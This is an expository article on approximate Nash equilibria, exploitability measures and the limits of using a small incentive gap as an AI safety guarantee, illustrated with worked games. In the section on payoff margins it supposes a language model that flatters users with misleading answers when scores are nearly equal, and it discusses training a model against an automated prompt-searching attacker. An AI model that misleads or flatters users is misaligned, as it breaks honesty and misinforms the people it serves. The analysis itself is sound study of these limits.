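# Approximate Nash Equilibria as Safety Guarantees

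## Approximate equilibrium and the inference from it to safety

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, a player may still gain by changing strategy alone, but by no more than a small amount, ε. AI researchers often describe trained agents in these terms, for example when they report that a poker program has low "exploitability". In some arguments about AI safety, a small ε is also a reason to expect the agents to behave well. How strongly it supports that expectation depends on what the definition does and doesn't specify.

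### A game with two vaults

Suppose a guard can watch one of two vaults each night, and a burglar can enter one. Vault A holds three gold bars and vault B holds one. The burglar gets nothing if he picks the watched vault and otherwise takes all the gold in the vault he enters, which the owner replaces by the next evening. The table gives the guard's payoffs, and the burglar's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

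| | Burglar enters A | Burglar enters B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard watches A** | 0 | −1 |
| **Guard watches B** | −3 | 0 |

Watching vault A every night is a pure strategy, and a poor one, because a burglar who knows the habit takes the bar from B every time. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and players compare expected payoffs, which are averages over the randomness. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given the others' strategies. If the guard watches A on 80% of nights, the burglar averages 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 bars a night by entering A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 by entering B, so his best response is to enter B always.

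In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the guard watches A with probability 3/4 and the burglar enters A with probability 1/4. The burglar then gains 0.75 bars a night on average from either vault, and the guard loses the same amount with either choice, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have a value, an expected payoff that each player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In this game, the value is −0.75 for the guard. He can hold his average loss to 0.75 against any burglar by mixing 3/4 to 1/4, and the burglar has a strategy that guarantees an average gain of 0.75 against any guard.

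### Measuring the gap

Let σ stand for a strategy profile, a list with one strategy for each player, and let σ₋ᵢ stand for the strategies of everyone except player i. If uᵢ(σ) is the expected payoff of player i, then the incentive gap of that player is

δᵢ(σ) = max uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ),

where the maximum runs over all strategies σ′ᵢ that player i could use instead. In words, it is what a best response would earn minus what the player earns now. The profile σ is an ε-equilibrium if δᵢ(σ) ≤ ε for every player, and a Nash equilibrium if this holds with ε = 0. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and learning algorithms, sets out the definition in this form. (A stricter notion, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, also requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to be within ε of the best one.)

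Exploitability is defined for two-player zero-sum games and, in its basic form, measures how far a single strategy's worst-case expected payoff falls below the value of the game. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) writes it for player 1 as v₁ − min u₁(σ₁, σ₂), where v₁ is the value and the minimum is over the opponent's strategies σ₂. NashConv applies to a whole strategy profile in any game and is the sum of the players' incentive gaps.

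The vault game shows how these easily confused quantities can differ. If the guard watches A with probability 0.8 and the burglar enters A with probability 0.35, the guard loses 0.73 bars a night on average. The guard could cut his loss to 0.65 by always watching A, and the burglar could raise his take to 0.80 by always entering B.

| Quantity | How it arises | Bars a night |
|---|---|---|
| Guard's exploitability | 0.80 − 0.75 | 0.05 |
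| Burglar's exploitability | 0.75 − 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Guard's incentive gap | 0.73 − 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Burglar's incentive gap | 0.80 − 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Smallest ε for which the pair is an ε-equilibrium | larger of the two gaps | 0.08 |
| NashConv | sum of the two gaps | 0.15 |
| NashConv per player | half the sum | 0.075 |

Researchers use the word "exploitability" for several of these figures. *OpenSpiel* divides NashConv by the number of players, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise takes half the sum. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the whole sum and defines an ε-equilibrium as a profile whose sum is at most ε. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* uses the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities, here 0.10. So the same pair of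 strategies could be reported as having an exploitability of 0.075, 0.10 or 0.15. With two players, the conventions differ by at most a factor of two. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, state that the gaps of an ε-equilibrium sum to at most 2ε, and that a profile whose gaps sum to ε is an ε-equilibrium.

The unit of payoff matters far more. If a gold bar is worth 50,000 dollars, the ε of 0.08 bars becomes an ε of 4,000 dollars, though neither player has changed anything. Theorists usually deal with this by normalisation: they rescale the payoffs so that all of them lie between 0 and 1, as Li and colleagues do in their definition. In the vault game that means adding 3 to the guard's payoffs and dividing by 3, which turns 0.08 into about 0.027. (On a scale from −1 to 1, which some authors prefer, the figure would be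 twice as large.)

A normalised ε is therefore a fraction of the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game, and a single extreme payoff can set that difference. If vault A held 3,000 bars instead of three, the same normalised ε of 0.027 would allow a player to gain 80 bars a night by deviating, even though the other vault holds only one. An ε means very little without its unit and the convention used to calculate it. Poker researchers avoid normalisation and often report milliblinds per hand, which are thousandths of the larger forced bet. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, notes that the original works sometimes report exploitability and sometimes NashConv, possibly in milliblinds, and converts the results to a single measure before comparing them.

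### Why researchers settle for approximation

One reason for using approximate equilibria is that a computer can't always write down an exact one in digits. A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, but a three-player game may not. In 1951, Nash gave the example of a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has probabilities involving the square root of 321. A program that prints these probabilities as a finite string of digits can only approximate them.

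Some games that can go on forever have no exact equilibrium. A simple example goes back to Hugh Everett, who studied what he called recursive games in the 1950s. One player hides a penny heads up or tails up, and the other guesses. If the guess is right, the guesser wins the penny and the game ends. If she says "heads" and is wrong, the game ends and she gets nothing. If she says "tails" and is wrong, they play again, and if play never ends she also gets nothing.

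Suppose the guesser says "heads" with a small probability ε in every round and "tails" otherwise. If the hider shows tails, she wins with probability 1 − ε and loses for good with probability ε. If he shows heads, she wins at once with probability ε and otherwise goes on to the next round. If he showed heads forever, she would eventually win, after 100 rounds on average when ε = 0.01. Her expected winnings are therefore at least 1 − ε pennies whatever the hider does. Since she can never win more than one penny, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and the pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium.

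Yet she cannot guarantee the full penny. If she never says "heads", the hider can show heads forever and she gets nothing. Otherwise, there is a first round in which she might say "heads", and the hider can show tails in that round and heads in every round before it, so she loses with positive probability. A Nash equilibrium would have to pay her the full penny, because she can secure any amount below that, and her strategy would have to guarantee the penny against every hider. No strategy does, so the game has ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no Nash equilibrium. *Recursive matrix games* (1972) proves, for a tidied version of Everett's class, that each game has a value and that each player can come within any positive ε of it with a stationary strategy, one that uses the same probabilities every time.

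For ordinary finite games, the obstacle is computing time. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently once someone has written out the payoff table. For general games, the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, because following a path from a known starting point leads to one, but the path may be extremely long and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in that class, which most computer scientists think unlikely. Li and colleagues trace how the hardness proofs progressed from games with four players to three, and finally to two, the simplest case.

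Allowing some error makes an equilibrium only somewhat easier to find. The problem stays PPAD-hard if ε must shrink as an inverse polynomial in the size of the game. For a fixed ε, a brute-force search takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. The best guarantee that Li and colleagues report for a polynomial-time algorithm in two-player games is an ε just above 1/3 on normalised payoffs, so a player might still gain about a third of the payoff range by deviating. These are worst-case results. Games with randomly drawn payoffs are usually much easier, and for two-player games of this kind, there is an algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability.

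The last reason, which applies to nearly every trained agent, is that training stops. Most game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind several poker programs that beat professionals, is a well-understood example. It starts all players on uniformly random play. After each pass through the game, it calculates how much better each action at each decision point would have done than the strategy in use, and adds this "regret" to a running total for that action. In the next pass, it plays each action in proportion to its total and drops those whose total is negative. For two-player zero-sum games in which players remember their past observations, Murphy gives the guarantee that after t passes the result is an ε-equilibrium, with ε proportional to 1/√t and a constant that grows with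 the number of decision points. A guarantee ten times tighter therefore takes a hundred times as many passes, and no finite number of passes brings the guaranteed ε to zero.

Agents built on neural networks lack even this schedule. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tracked NashConv during training in Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for exact calculation, and the curves eventually levelled off. In larger games, researchers can't compute the best response in the definition exactly, so they have to estimate it.

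### Learning rules that cannot settle

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games, no learning rule of a broad kind guarantees that players who keep adjusting to each other will end up near an equilibrium in the long run. These rules take the players' current mixed strategies and return the next ones, continuously and without using chance or memory.

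The result depends on a demanding definition of convergence, which *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) states in terms of a height function on the space of strategy profiles. The height must fall along every path of play outside the equilibria, and it must be the same at all equilibria in a connected piece. The paper's counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If such a height function existed, play from every starting point would run downhill towards the loop, and the rule governing play would in effect continuously squeeze the whole space of profiles into a thin tube around it. This is topologically impossible because the tube has a hole and the space does not.

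When ε is small, replacing equilibria with ε-equilibria thickens the loop but doesn't fill the hole. According to calculations from 2022, the hole remains up to an ε of at least 0.09 on normalised payoffs and closes before ε reaches 0.12. The hole also remains when the payoffs change slightly, so the approximate version of the theorem covers a set of games with positive measure, meaning that a randomly drawn game has some chance of being in the set.

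The theorem has several limits. The approximate version assumes that the rule stays fixed at every ε-equilibrium. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance. Two players who jump to random strategies will eventually land on an ε-equilibrium, though it may take exponential time. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the original proof, add in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact version needs both the strong notion of convergence and a degenerate game, one in which numerical coincidences create extra best responses. In games without such coincidences, a rule can converge by picking one equilibrium and heading straight for it, but computing the first step requires finding that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that converges in all games must be intractable in this way, unless PPAD problems turn out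 to be easy.

None of this applies to two-player zero-sum games, where several learning methods provably converge. Outside that class, no known method that players can compute efficiently at each step is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, so a developer who claims a small incentive gap has to establish it for the agents in question.

### From a small gap to safe behaviour

Descriptions of exploitability often combine two ideas. In a single sentence, *Easy as ABCs* (2024), a paper on learning algorithms for games, describes it as a common measure of a policy's distance from a Nash equilibrium and as a bound on the worst losses from playing that policy. The bound is about payoffs, but "distance" suggests something about the agent's behavior, which is usually what a safety argument is about.

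A developer might train a language model against an automated attacker, a second model that searches for prompts that make the first one misbehave. Training would continue until neither model seemed able to improve its score by more than a little. The developer would like to conclude that the first model will behave safely after release, but that conclusion requires three premises.

1. Training produced a small incentive gap. In the game that the developer set up, with the payoffs that the developer chose, neither the model nor the attacker could gain more than a small ε by changing strategy alone.
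2. A small incentive gap means behaviour close to that of an equilibrium. The model does roughly what it would do in some exact equilibrium of that game, including in the situations that matter for safety.
3. Equilibrium behaviour is safe. A model that played its part in an exact equilibrium would act as the developer wants it to act.

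## What a small incentive gap guarantees in different kinds of game

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small incentive gap protects each player against every opponent, including opponents unlike any seen in training. That protection fails in most other games, and it never extends to people who aren't players.

### Two players with opposed interests

Suppose (σ₁, σ₂) is an ε-equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Let u be player 1's expected payoff and v the value of the game to her. We can show in two steps that σ₁ guarantees her at least v − 2ε.

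1. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees v against anyone, so it would earn at least v against σ₂. She can't gain more than ε by switching to it, so u(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ v − ε.
2. Whatever player 2 gains, player 1 loses. Player 2 can't gain more than ε by switching from σ₂ to some other strategy τ, so u(σ₁, τ) ≥ u(σ₁, σ₂) − ε.

Together, these give u(σ₁, τ) ≥ v − 2ε for every τ. The same argument with the roles reversed covers player 2.

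In the vault game, the guard who watches A with probability 0.8 was part of an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.08, and the value was −0.75. So no burglar can take more than 0.91 bars a night from him on average. The true worst case is 0.80, which makes the bound loose here, but in other games it is exact. Suppose player 1 can choose between an action that always pays 0 and one that costs her ε if player 2 plays left and 2ε if player 2 plays right. The value is 0. If she takes the costly action and player 2 plays left, each could gain exactly ε by switching, and a new opponent who plays right would cost her the full 2ε. (If ε is the sum of both players' gaps, as in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), the guarantee is v − ε.)

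Poker players usually alternate seats, which improves the bound. The value of one seat cancels the value of the other, and the exploitabilities of the two strategies add up to at most 2ε, so a program that plays both seats equally often loses at most ε a hand on average. If ε is one milliblind and the larger forced bet is 100 dollars, the expected loss is at most 10 cents a hand, or 1,000 dollars over 10,000 hands. With ε = 0, the program can't lose on average, a property that *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls "unbeatability".

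The proof works for any opponent strategy τ, so the bound holds even if the opponent is irrational or knows player 1's probabilities exactly. It also holds if the two players follow different equilibria. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that in these games the equilibrium strategies are exactly the maximin strategies, the ones with the best worst-case payoff, so any of them guarantees the value of the game.

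However, exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case. The same work notes that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

### Two players who need to coordinate

If one player's gain is not the other's loss, an opponent can hurt a player without gaining anything, so the opponent's small incentive gap no longer limits the damage. In the following game, both players want to make the same choice.

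| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −100, −100 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from either one ends up worse off, here by 101. Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents for this game, and one pair settles on A and the other on B. Each developer can truthfully report an incentive gap of zero. If an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, both lose 100. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would have an expected payoff of −49.5 whatever the other player did, which is better than the trained agents' worst case of −100.

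*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a milder version of this game, in which the payoff for a mismatch is 0, to introduce a quantity called vulnerability. A strategy's vulnerability is its payoff against its training partners minus the lowest payoff it could get against a given set of new ones. In the table above, an exact equilibrium has a vulnerability of 101, and increasing the penalty for mismatches would raise this without limit while ε stayed at zero.

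Adding a third player to make the payoffs sum to zero doesn't make the original two any safer. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* points out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when a "dummy" player is added who has no choices to make and receives whatever the other two lose. In the coordination game, the dummy would receive 200 from a mismatch, and the two agents would lose as much as before.

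### Three or more players

A small incentive gap limits only what a player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a game with three or more players, two can change strategy at once, and the gap does not limit how this affects the others.

MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attack takes, say, 50 points from its victim and gives them to the attacker, except that player 0 loses nothing while defending and mutual attacks cancel out. Suppose player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. Everyone gets 0. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, he would win 50 points from her and lose 50 to player 2, so neither he nor player 2 gains by switching. Player 0 gains nothing by defending, since nobody is attacking her. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, but if players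 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while she relaxes, she loses 100.

She could have avoided this at no loss by defending, which gives her a payoff of 0 whatever the others do. But relaxing gives her the same payoff as long as the others keep fighting each other, so the equilibrium condition does not favour either action.

Players who cooperate deliberately can do this kind of damage repeatedly. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) analyses the Lemonade Stand game, in which three players each choose one of twelve places on an island for their stand each day, and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. If two players work together against a third who picks places at random, they earn 9 each on average and the third earns 6. An equal split would give each player 8.

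MacQueen and Wright recover a guarantee for some multiplayer games, those close to a sum of separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, in which the two payoffs always add up to a constant. They also require that whenever the players are near equilibrium in the whole game, each pair is near equilibrium in its own game, with no incentive gap above some γ. Because each pair's payoffs add up to a constant, an opponent who can gain at most γ by changing strategy can reduce the player's payoff by at most γ. If the game splits up exactly, a player with n − 1 opponents therefore loses at most (n − 1)γ, however many of them change strategy. In Offense-Defense, γ is 50 and player 0 has two opponents, which gives the loss of 100. From experiments on Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play ends up in a part of the game that nearly has the required structure. That might explain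 why programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without any theoretical guarantee.

In games with several players, methods that minimise regret are in general guaranteed only to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be linked, as a traffic light links drivers' choices at a crossroads. During training, the agents' shared history can provide this link. If a developer then deploys the agents separately, they lose that link, and their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium even if each agent plays its own part of the same correlated equilibrium.

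### Leaders and near-optimal followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. Police who publish patrol probabilities are leaders in this sense, and some researchers model debate training between AI systems as a Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the strategy that is best for it given that the follower will respond optimally, and the follower does respond optimally. The usual version, the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, also assumes that the follower breaks ties between equally good responses in the leader's favor.

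Suppose a company hires a contractor and announces how often it will inspect the work. The contractor then decides how to work without knowing whether the company will inspect this job. The table gives the company's payoff first.

| | Contractor works carefully | Contractor cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does not inspect** | 10, 1.00 | 0, 0.99 |
| **Company inspects** | 9, 1.00 | 0, 0.60 |

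In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the company never inspects, the contractor works carefully because that pays 0.01 more than cutting corners, and the company earns 10. If the contractor overlooks that 0.01, or the company has misjudged the contractor's payoffs by slightly more than 0.01, the contractor will cut corners and the company will earn nothing. The contractor's incentive gap, as follower, is then 0.01, while the company, as leader, loses 10, which is a thousand times as much.

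Near-ties of this kind are common because optimising the leader's strategy tends to produce them. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example, again with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is (a, c), and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to a 50–50 mix of a and b gets 3.5, because the follower then prefers d. The leader's payoff keeps rising with the probability of a until that probability reaches 2/3, where the follower is indifferent between c and d. The leader then gets about 3.67 if the follower plays d but 1.67 if the follower plays c. So at the leader's theoretical optimum, the follower has no reason to choose d, which the leader wants, over c. Lowering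 the probability of a to 0.65 reduces the leader's payoff by only about 0.02 and makes d better than c for the follower by 0.05.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, turn this adjustment into a general method. They assume that the follower may choose any reply whose payoff is less than δ below the best one, and will choose whichever of these is worst for the leader. The leader picks the strategy that does best under this assumption, and they prove that such a strategy always exists. The leader's loss compared with the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. For every follower action, the leader has some strategy that makes that action the follower's best reply by a margin of at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ.

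The proof constructs a strategy in which the leader plays the ordinary Stackelberg strategy most of the time and, with probability δ/Δ, the strategy that gives the desired reply its large margin. In the inspection game, Gan and colleagues' condition on Δ fails because cutting corners is never the contractor's best reply. But the construction needs a margin only for careful work, and inspecting every job makes careful work better for the contractor by 0.40. To guard against a contractor who might accept a payoff almost 0.02 below the best available, the company can inspect 0.02/0.40 = 5% of jobs. Careful work is then better by about 0.03, and the company earns 9.95.

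Once δ reaches Δ, the leader's best guaranteed payoff can drop abruptly as δ grows. Finding a near-optimal robust strategy is also NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist, though Gan and colleagues give a quasi-polynomial one. The maximin strategy, which plans for the worst possible reply, is an inadequate shortcut. In one of their examples, it guarantees the leader only 1/4 against near-optimal followers, as does the ordinary Stackelberg strategy, while the robust strategy guarantees 1/2.

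Pita and colleagues tested a similar idea on people. They based their experiment on Los Angeles International Airport, where a Stackelberg solver had scheduled security patrols since 2007. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and students chose a door to rob, earning or losing 15 cents a point. In three of the four sets of payoffs, tiny departures from the attacker's best reply could greatly lower the guards' score. The new algorithm protected against any reply within 2.5 points of the attacker's best, on a scale from −10 to 10. It could also allow for anchoring, people's tendency to assume that all the doors are equally well guarded until they see evidence otherwise.

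With the payoffs that made small departures most harmful, and with students who knew the guards' exact probabilities, one version of the new algorithm averaged −0.33 points for the guards, against −2.19 for the standard solver. That version also corrected for anchoring, so the gain can't be credited entirely to protection against near-optimal replies, but the version without the correction also beat the standard solver in this condition. Where small departures did less harm, the standard solver did significantly better than every alternative when students knew the probabilities. Protecting against mistakes that people don't make, or that do little harm, lowers the guards' score. The last set of payoffs was zero-sum, so the protection didn't change the guards' strategy, because any mistake by an attacker in a zero-sum game only helps the defender.

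A leader with several followers must also consider that they may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) argues that she often has no reason to expect the equilibrium she prefers, since another may be better for every follower. It therefore has the leader plan for the equilibrium that is worst for her.

### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a solution for general games that lies between trusting opponents to be rational and assuming that they are all hostile. Each opponent plays a best response with probability 1 − q, and with probability q does whatever is worst for the player who needs protection. That player best-responds to the mixture. (Ganzfried writes ε for this probability, which has nothing to do with an incentive gap.)

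One of Ganzfried's examples is a security game in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. In one equilibrium, the defender's expected payoff is about −0.96 and the attacker is indifferent between the targets. The attacker could therefore always choose the first target without losing anything, which would lower the defender's average payoff to about −3.06. The defender also has a maximin strategy that guarantees −0.96 against any attacker, so the equilibrium strategy adds risk without improving the defender's expected payoff. Ganzfried finds that the equilibrium strategy remains the defender's part of a safe equilibrium until q reaches 0.314. Above 0.569 the defender plays the maximin strategy, and between those values a third strategy.

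In Offense-Defense, any positive q, however small, makes player 0 defend, because a hostile opponent would attack her if she relaxed. Safe equilibrium helps less in the coordination game. When q is below 1/2, the protected player chooses A in one safe equilibrium and B in another, so two agents that follow different safe equilibria still lose 100 each.

The definition also needs a value for q, which has to come from knowledge of the opponents. When there are several opponents, the definition assumes each hostile one chooses the most damaging strategy given what the others are doing. This is a weaker threat than a coalition that plans its attack together.

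Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every q, and that computing one is PPAD-hard for any fixed q below 1, just as computing a Nash equilibrium is. His exact algorithm took under a second on average for two players with 20 strategies each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five strategies each. A faster approximate method took about a second for two players with 25 strategies each, with average errors of at most 0.006 on payoffs between 0 and 1.

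### Harm to people outside the game

All of these guarantees concern only the players' payoffs. Suppose the burglar in the vault game can reach vault B only by breaking through a neighbour's wall, which does 20,000 dollars of damage. Neither the guard nor the burglar pays for the wall, so their payoffs and the equilibrium stay the same. The burglar still enters B on three nights out of four, and the neighbour loses an average of 15,000 dollars a night. The incentive gaps would still be zero if the damage were a hundred times as large.

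The same applies to a language model trained against an automated attacker. If the score in that game leaves out some kind of harm, a small ε does not limit that harm, even at an exact equilibrium. A small gap does limit how often a player takes actions that greatly lower its own score, so a developer can extend the bound to a harm by making the model's score depend on it.

Adding the victim to the game as another player is not enough, because he has no moves to make. He can never gain by changing strategy, so his incentive gap is zero however much he loses.

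## Why nearly equal payoffs allow very different behaviour

An incentive gap is a difference between two payoffs, so it restricts an action only according to how much payoff the player loses by taking it. A small gap means that the player rarely takes an action if the loss is large, but the player can take it every time if the loss is small enough. The second premise of the safety argument, that a small gap means behaviour close to that of an equilibrium, therefore depends on how much payoff players lose by choosing the alternatives.

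### Costly actions are rare, cheap ones need not be

Suppose a player chooses among several actions while everyone else's strategy stays the same. The payoff margin of an action is how much less it pays than the best one. If the player takes an action with probability p and its margin is d, moving that probability to the best action would raise the player's expected payoff by p × d. In an ε-equilibrium, no change of strategy gains more than ε, so

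p ≤ ε/d.

For an ε of 0.01, the bound works out as follows.

| Payoff margin of the action (d) | Highest probability it can have |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 or less | no limit |

The incentive gap is exactly the sum of p × d over all the player's actions, which is the average margin of the actions the player takes. In the vault game, the guard who watches A on 80% of nights faces a burglar who enters A with probability 0.35. The guard loses an average of 0.65 bars a night when he watches A and 1.05 when he watches B, so B has a margin of 0.4. He watches B 20% of the time, and 0.2 × 0.4 gives the gap of 0.08 in the earlier table.

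Suppose a developer scores a language model's answers from 0 to 1, and a candid answer to some question scores 0.90 while a flattering, misleading one scores 0.89. A model with an incentive gap ε of 0.01 could flatter the user never, half the time or always. If the misleading answer scored only 0.40, the same gap would allow the model to give it at most 2% of the time. Reducing ε limits flattery only once ε is smaller than the difference between the two scores. In the first example, a model with an ε of 0.005 could still give the misleading answer half the time.

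The margin also depends on what the other players do, and in a mixed equilibrium it is zero. Against the burglar's equilibrium strategy, the guard does equally well watching either vault, so his incentive gap is zero for every mix, including watching A every night. Only the burglar's gap restricts the guard, because if the guard always watched A, the burglar could gain 0.25 by always entering B. If the burglar keeps to his equilibrium strategy and his gap is at most 0.08, the guard must watch A with a probability between about 0.72 and 0.83. In other games, the opponent's incentives allow a much wider range of mixes.

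### Well-supported equilibria

The bound permits an action that lowers a player's expected payoff by 0.5 to occur in 2% of games, which may be too often if the action is dangerous. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter and excludes such an action, because every action a player uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best one. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary ε-equilibrium, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, a player who makes a mistake in 1% of games, losing 0.5 in expected payoff each time, has an incentive gap of only 0.005, but the profile isn't well-supported for any ε below 0.5.

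In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) prove that a fast algorithm can convert any ε²/8-equilibrium into the stricter kind, an ε-well-supported equilibrium, in three steps. The result applies to two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. Delete from each player's strategy every action that is at least ε/2 worse than the best. By the bound above, these actions had a total probability of at most (ε²/8)/(ε/2) = ε/4.
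2. Scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they again add up to 1.
3. Check the margins. Each player has moved at most ε/4 of probability, so the payoff of any action to the other player changes by at most ε/4, and the difference between two actions by at most ε/2. The surviving actions were less than ε/2 below the best, so they are now less than ε below it.

The original gap must be very small because it depends on the square of ε. To obtain a well-supported equilibrium with ε = 0.1, one has to start from an ordinary gap of 0.00125, and for ε = 0.01, from a gap of 0.0000125. The gap must be even smaller when there are more players. Rubinstein (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, gives a conversion for n players in which the well-supported ε is proportional to n√δ, where δ is the ordinary gap. With 100 players, an ordinary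 gap of one in a million becomes a well-supported ε of 0.1, up to a constant factor.

The algorithm also changes the strategies. A developer who proves that a well-supported equilibrium exists near a pair of trained agents learns nothing new about those agents, which still occasionally take actions that greatly reduce their payoffs until someone removes those actions. Even under the stricter definition, a player may always take an action whose payoff is up to ε below that of the best one.

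### A tiny gain and a large loss

Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009). Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 1 + ε/2, 1 | 500, 500 |

Player 1 always does better with D, by ε/2 if player 2 chooses L and by 500 if player 2 chooses R. When player 1 chooses D, player 2 prefers R. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (D, R), which gives each player 500.

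But (U, L) is an ε-equilibrium. Player 1 could gain only ε/2 by switching to D, and player 2 would lose by switching to R. Each player gets 1 instead of 500, and neither plays their Nash equilibrium action. The profile is also well-supported, since each player uses a single action whose payoff is within ε of the best. Requiring a smaller ε in advance does not prevent this, because a game of this form exists for every positive ε.

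The two outcomes are so far apart because the incentive gap measures only what a player can gain by switching while the other player's strategy stays fixed. At (U, L), player 1 gains ε/2 by switching to D. The gap there doesn't include the larger incentives that follow. Once player 1 has switched, R is worth 499 more than L to player 2, and once player 2 has moved to R, D is worth 500 more than U to player 1.

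People who design equilibrium-finding algorithms have the same problem. Blum, Shelton and Koller caution in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) that an ε-equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it, so finding an ε-equilibrium does not necessarily help to find an exact one.

### The traveller's dilemma

Sometimes a long series of small incentives separates an approximate equilibrium from the exact one. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each, separately, to state the value. It pays both the lower of the two claims, but adds a reward R for the traveller who claimed less and deducts R from the other's payment. If the claims are equal, each traveller receives the amount claimed.

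Whenever both travellers make the same claim above the minimum, either can gain R − 1 by claiming one unit less. If R is greater than 1, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to claim the minimum. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025) points out that this prediction is the same for every such R. In the version described in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, claims run from 2 to 100 dollars and R is 2 dollars. If both travellers claim 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99, so the incentive gap is one dollar, slightly under 1% of the range of payoffs. Yet each traveller gets 100 dollars when both claim 100, compared with 2 dollars at the equilibrium.

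Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested the traveller's dilemma and other games that participants played only once. For each game, they looked for one set of payoffs under which people behaved as the equilibrium predicts, then changed the payoffs so that the prediction failed. In the traveller's dilemma, claims could range from 180 to 300 cents, and they changed only R.

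| | High penalty | Low penalty |
|---|---|---|
| R | 180 cents | 5 cents |
| Equilibrium claim | 180 cents | 180 cents |
| Gain from undercutting when both claim 300 | 179 cents | 4 cents |
| That gain as a share of the payoff range | 37% | 3% |
| Average claim in the experiment | 201 cents | 280 cents |

Close to 80% of the participants claimed about the minimum when the penalty was high, and roughly the same share claimed the maximum when it was low. The equilibrium is the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. But the incentive to claim less than the maximum is about 45 times larger with the high penalty.

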